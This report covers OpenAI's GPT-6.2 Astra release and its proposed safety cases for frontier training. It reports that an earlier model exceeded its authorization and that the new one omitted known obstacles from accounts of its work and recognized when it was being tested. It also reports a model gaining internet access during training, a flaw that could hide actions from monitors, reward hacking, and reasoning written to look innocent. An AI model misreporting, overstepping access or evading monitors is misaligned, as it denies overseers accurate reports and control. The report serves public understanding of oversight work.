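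OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 after scrapping an earlier model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the scrapped model fell short in staying within its authorization and in telling users what work it had done. In safety documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI was investigating why.

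Outsiders can't tell how much better the released model is without comparable figures for the one OpenAI withheld. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, good test results are weaker evidence that it is ready for release.

### Evidence before training continues

On the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, OpenAI also proposed checks for an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be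 hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in these industries.

Several of the guidelines are meant to prevent models from cheating during training or to keep cheating detectable. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid reinforcing reward hacks, have both people and AI agents check training datasets, and adjust graders to penalize attempts to exploit a test. They should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. If the reward depended on that reasoning, a model could learn to write reasoning that looks innocent, and monitors would lose a way to detect cheating. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not govern how a company uses or releases the finished model.

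OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited internet access. It resumed on October 1 after tightening security and blocking that access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let a model hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

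Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want companies across the industry to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Stiennon and colleagues made a narrower version of this point in 2020, about tasks whose results people can't easily judge.

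The proposal depends on a measure of capability that companies can share. OpenAI favors combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.
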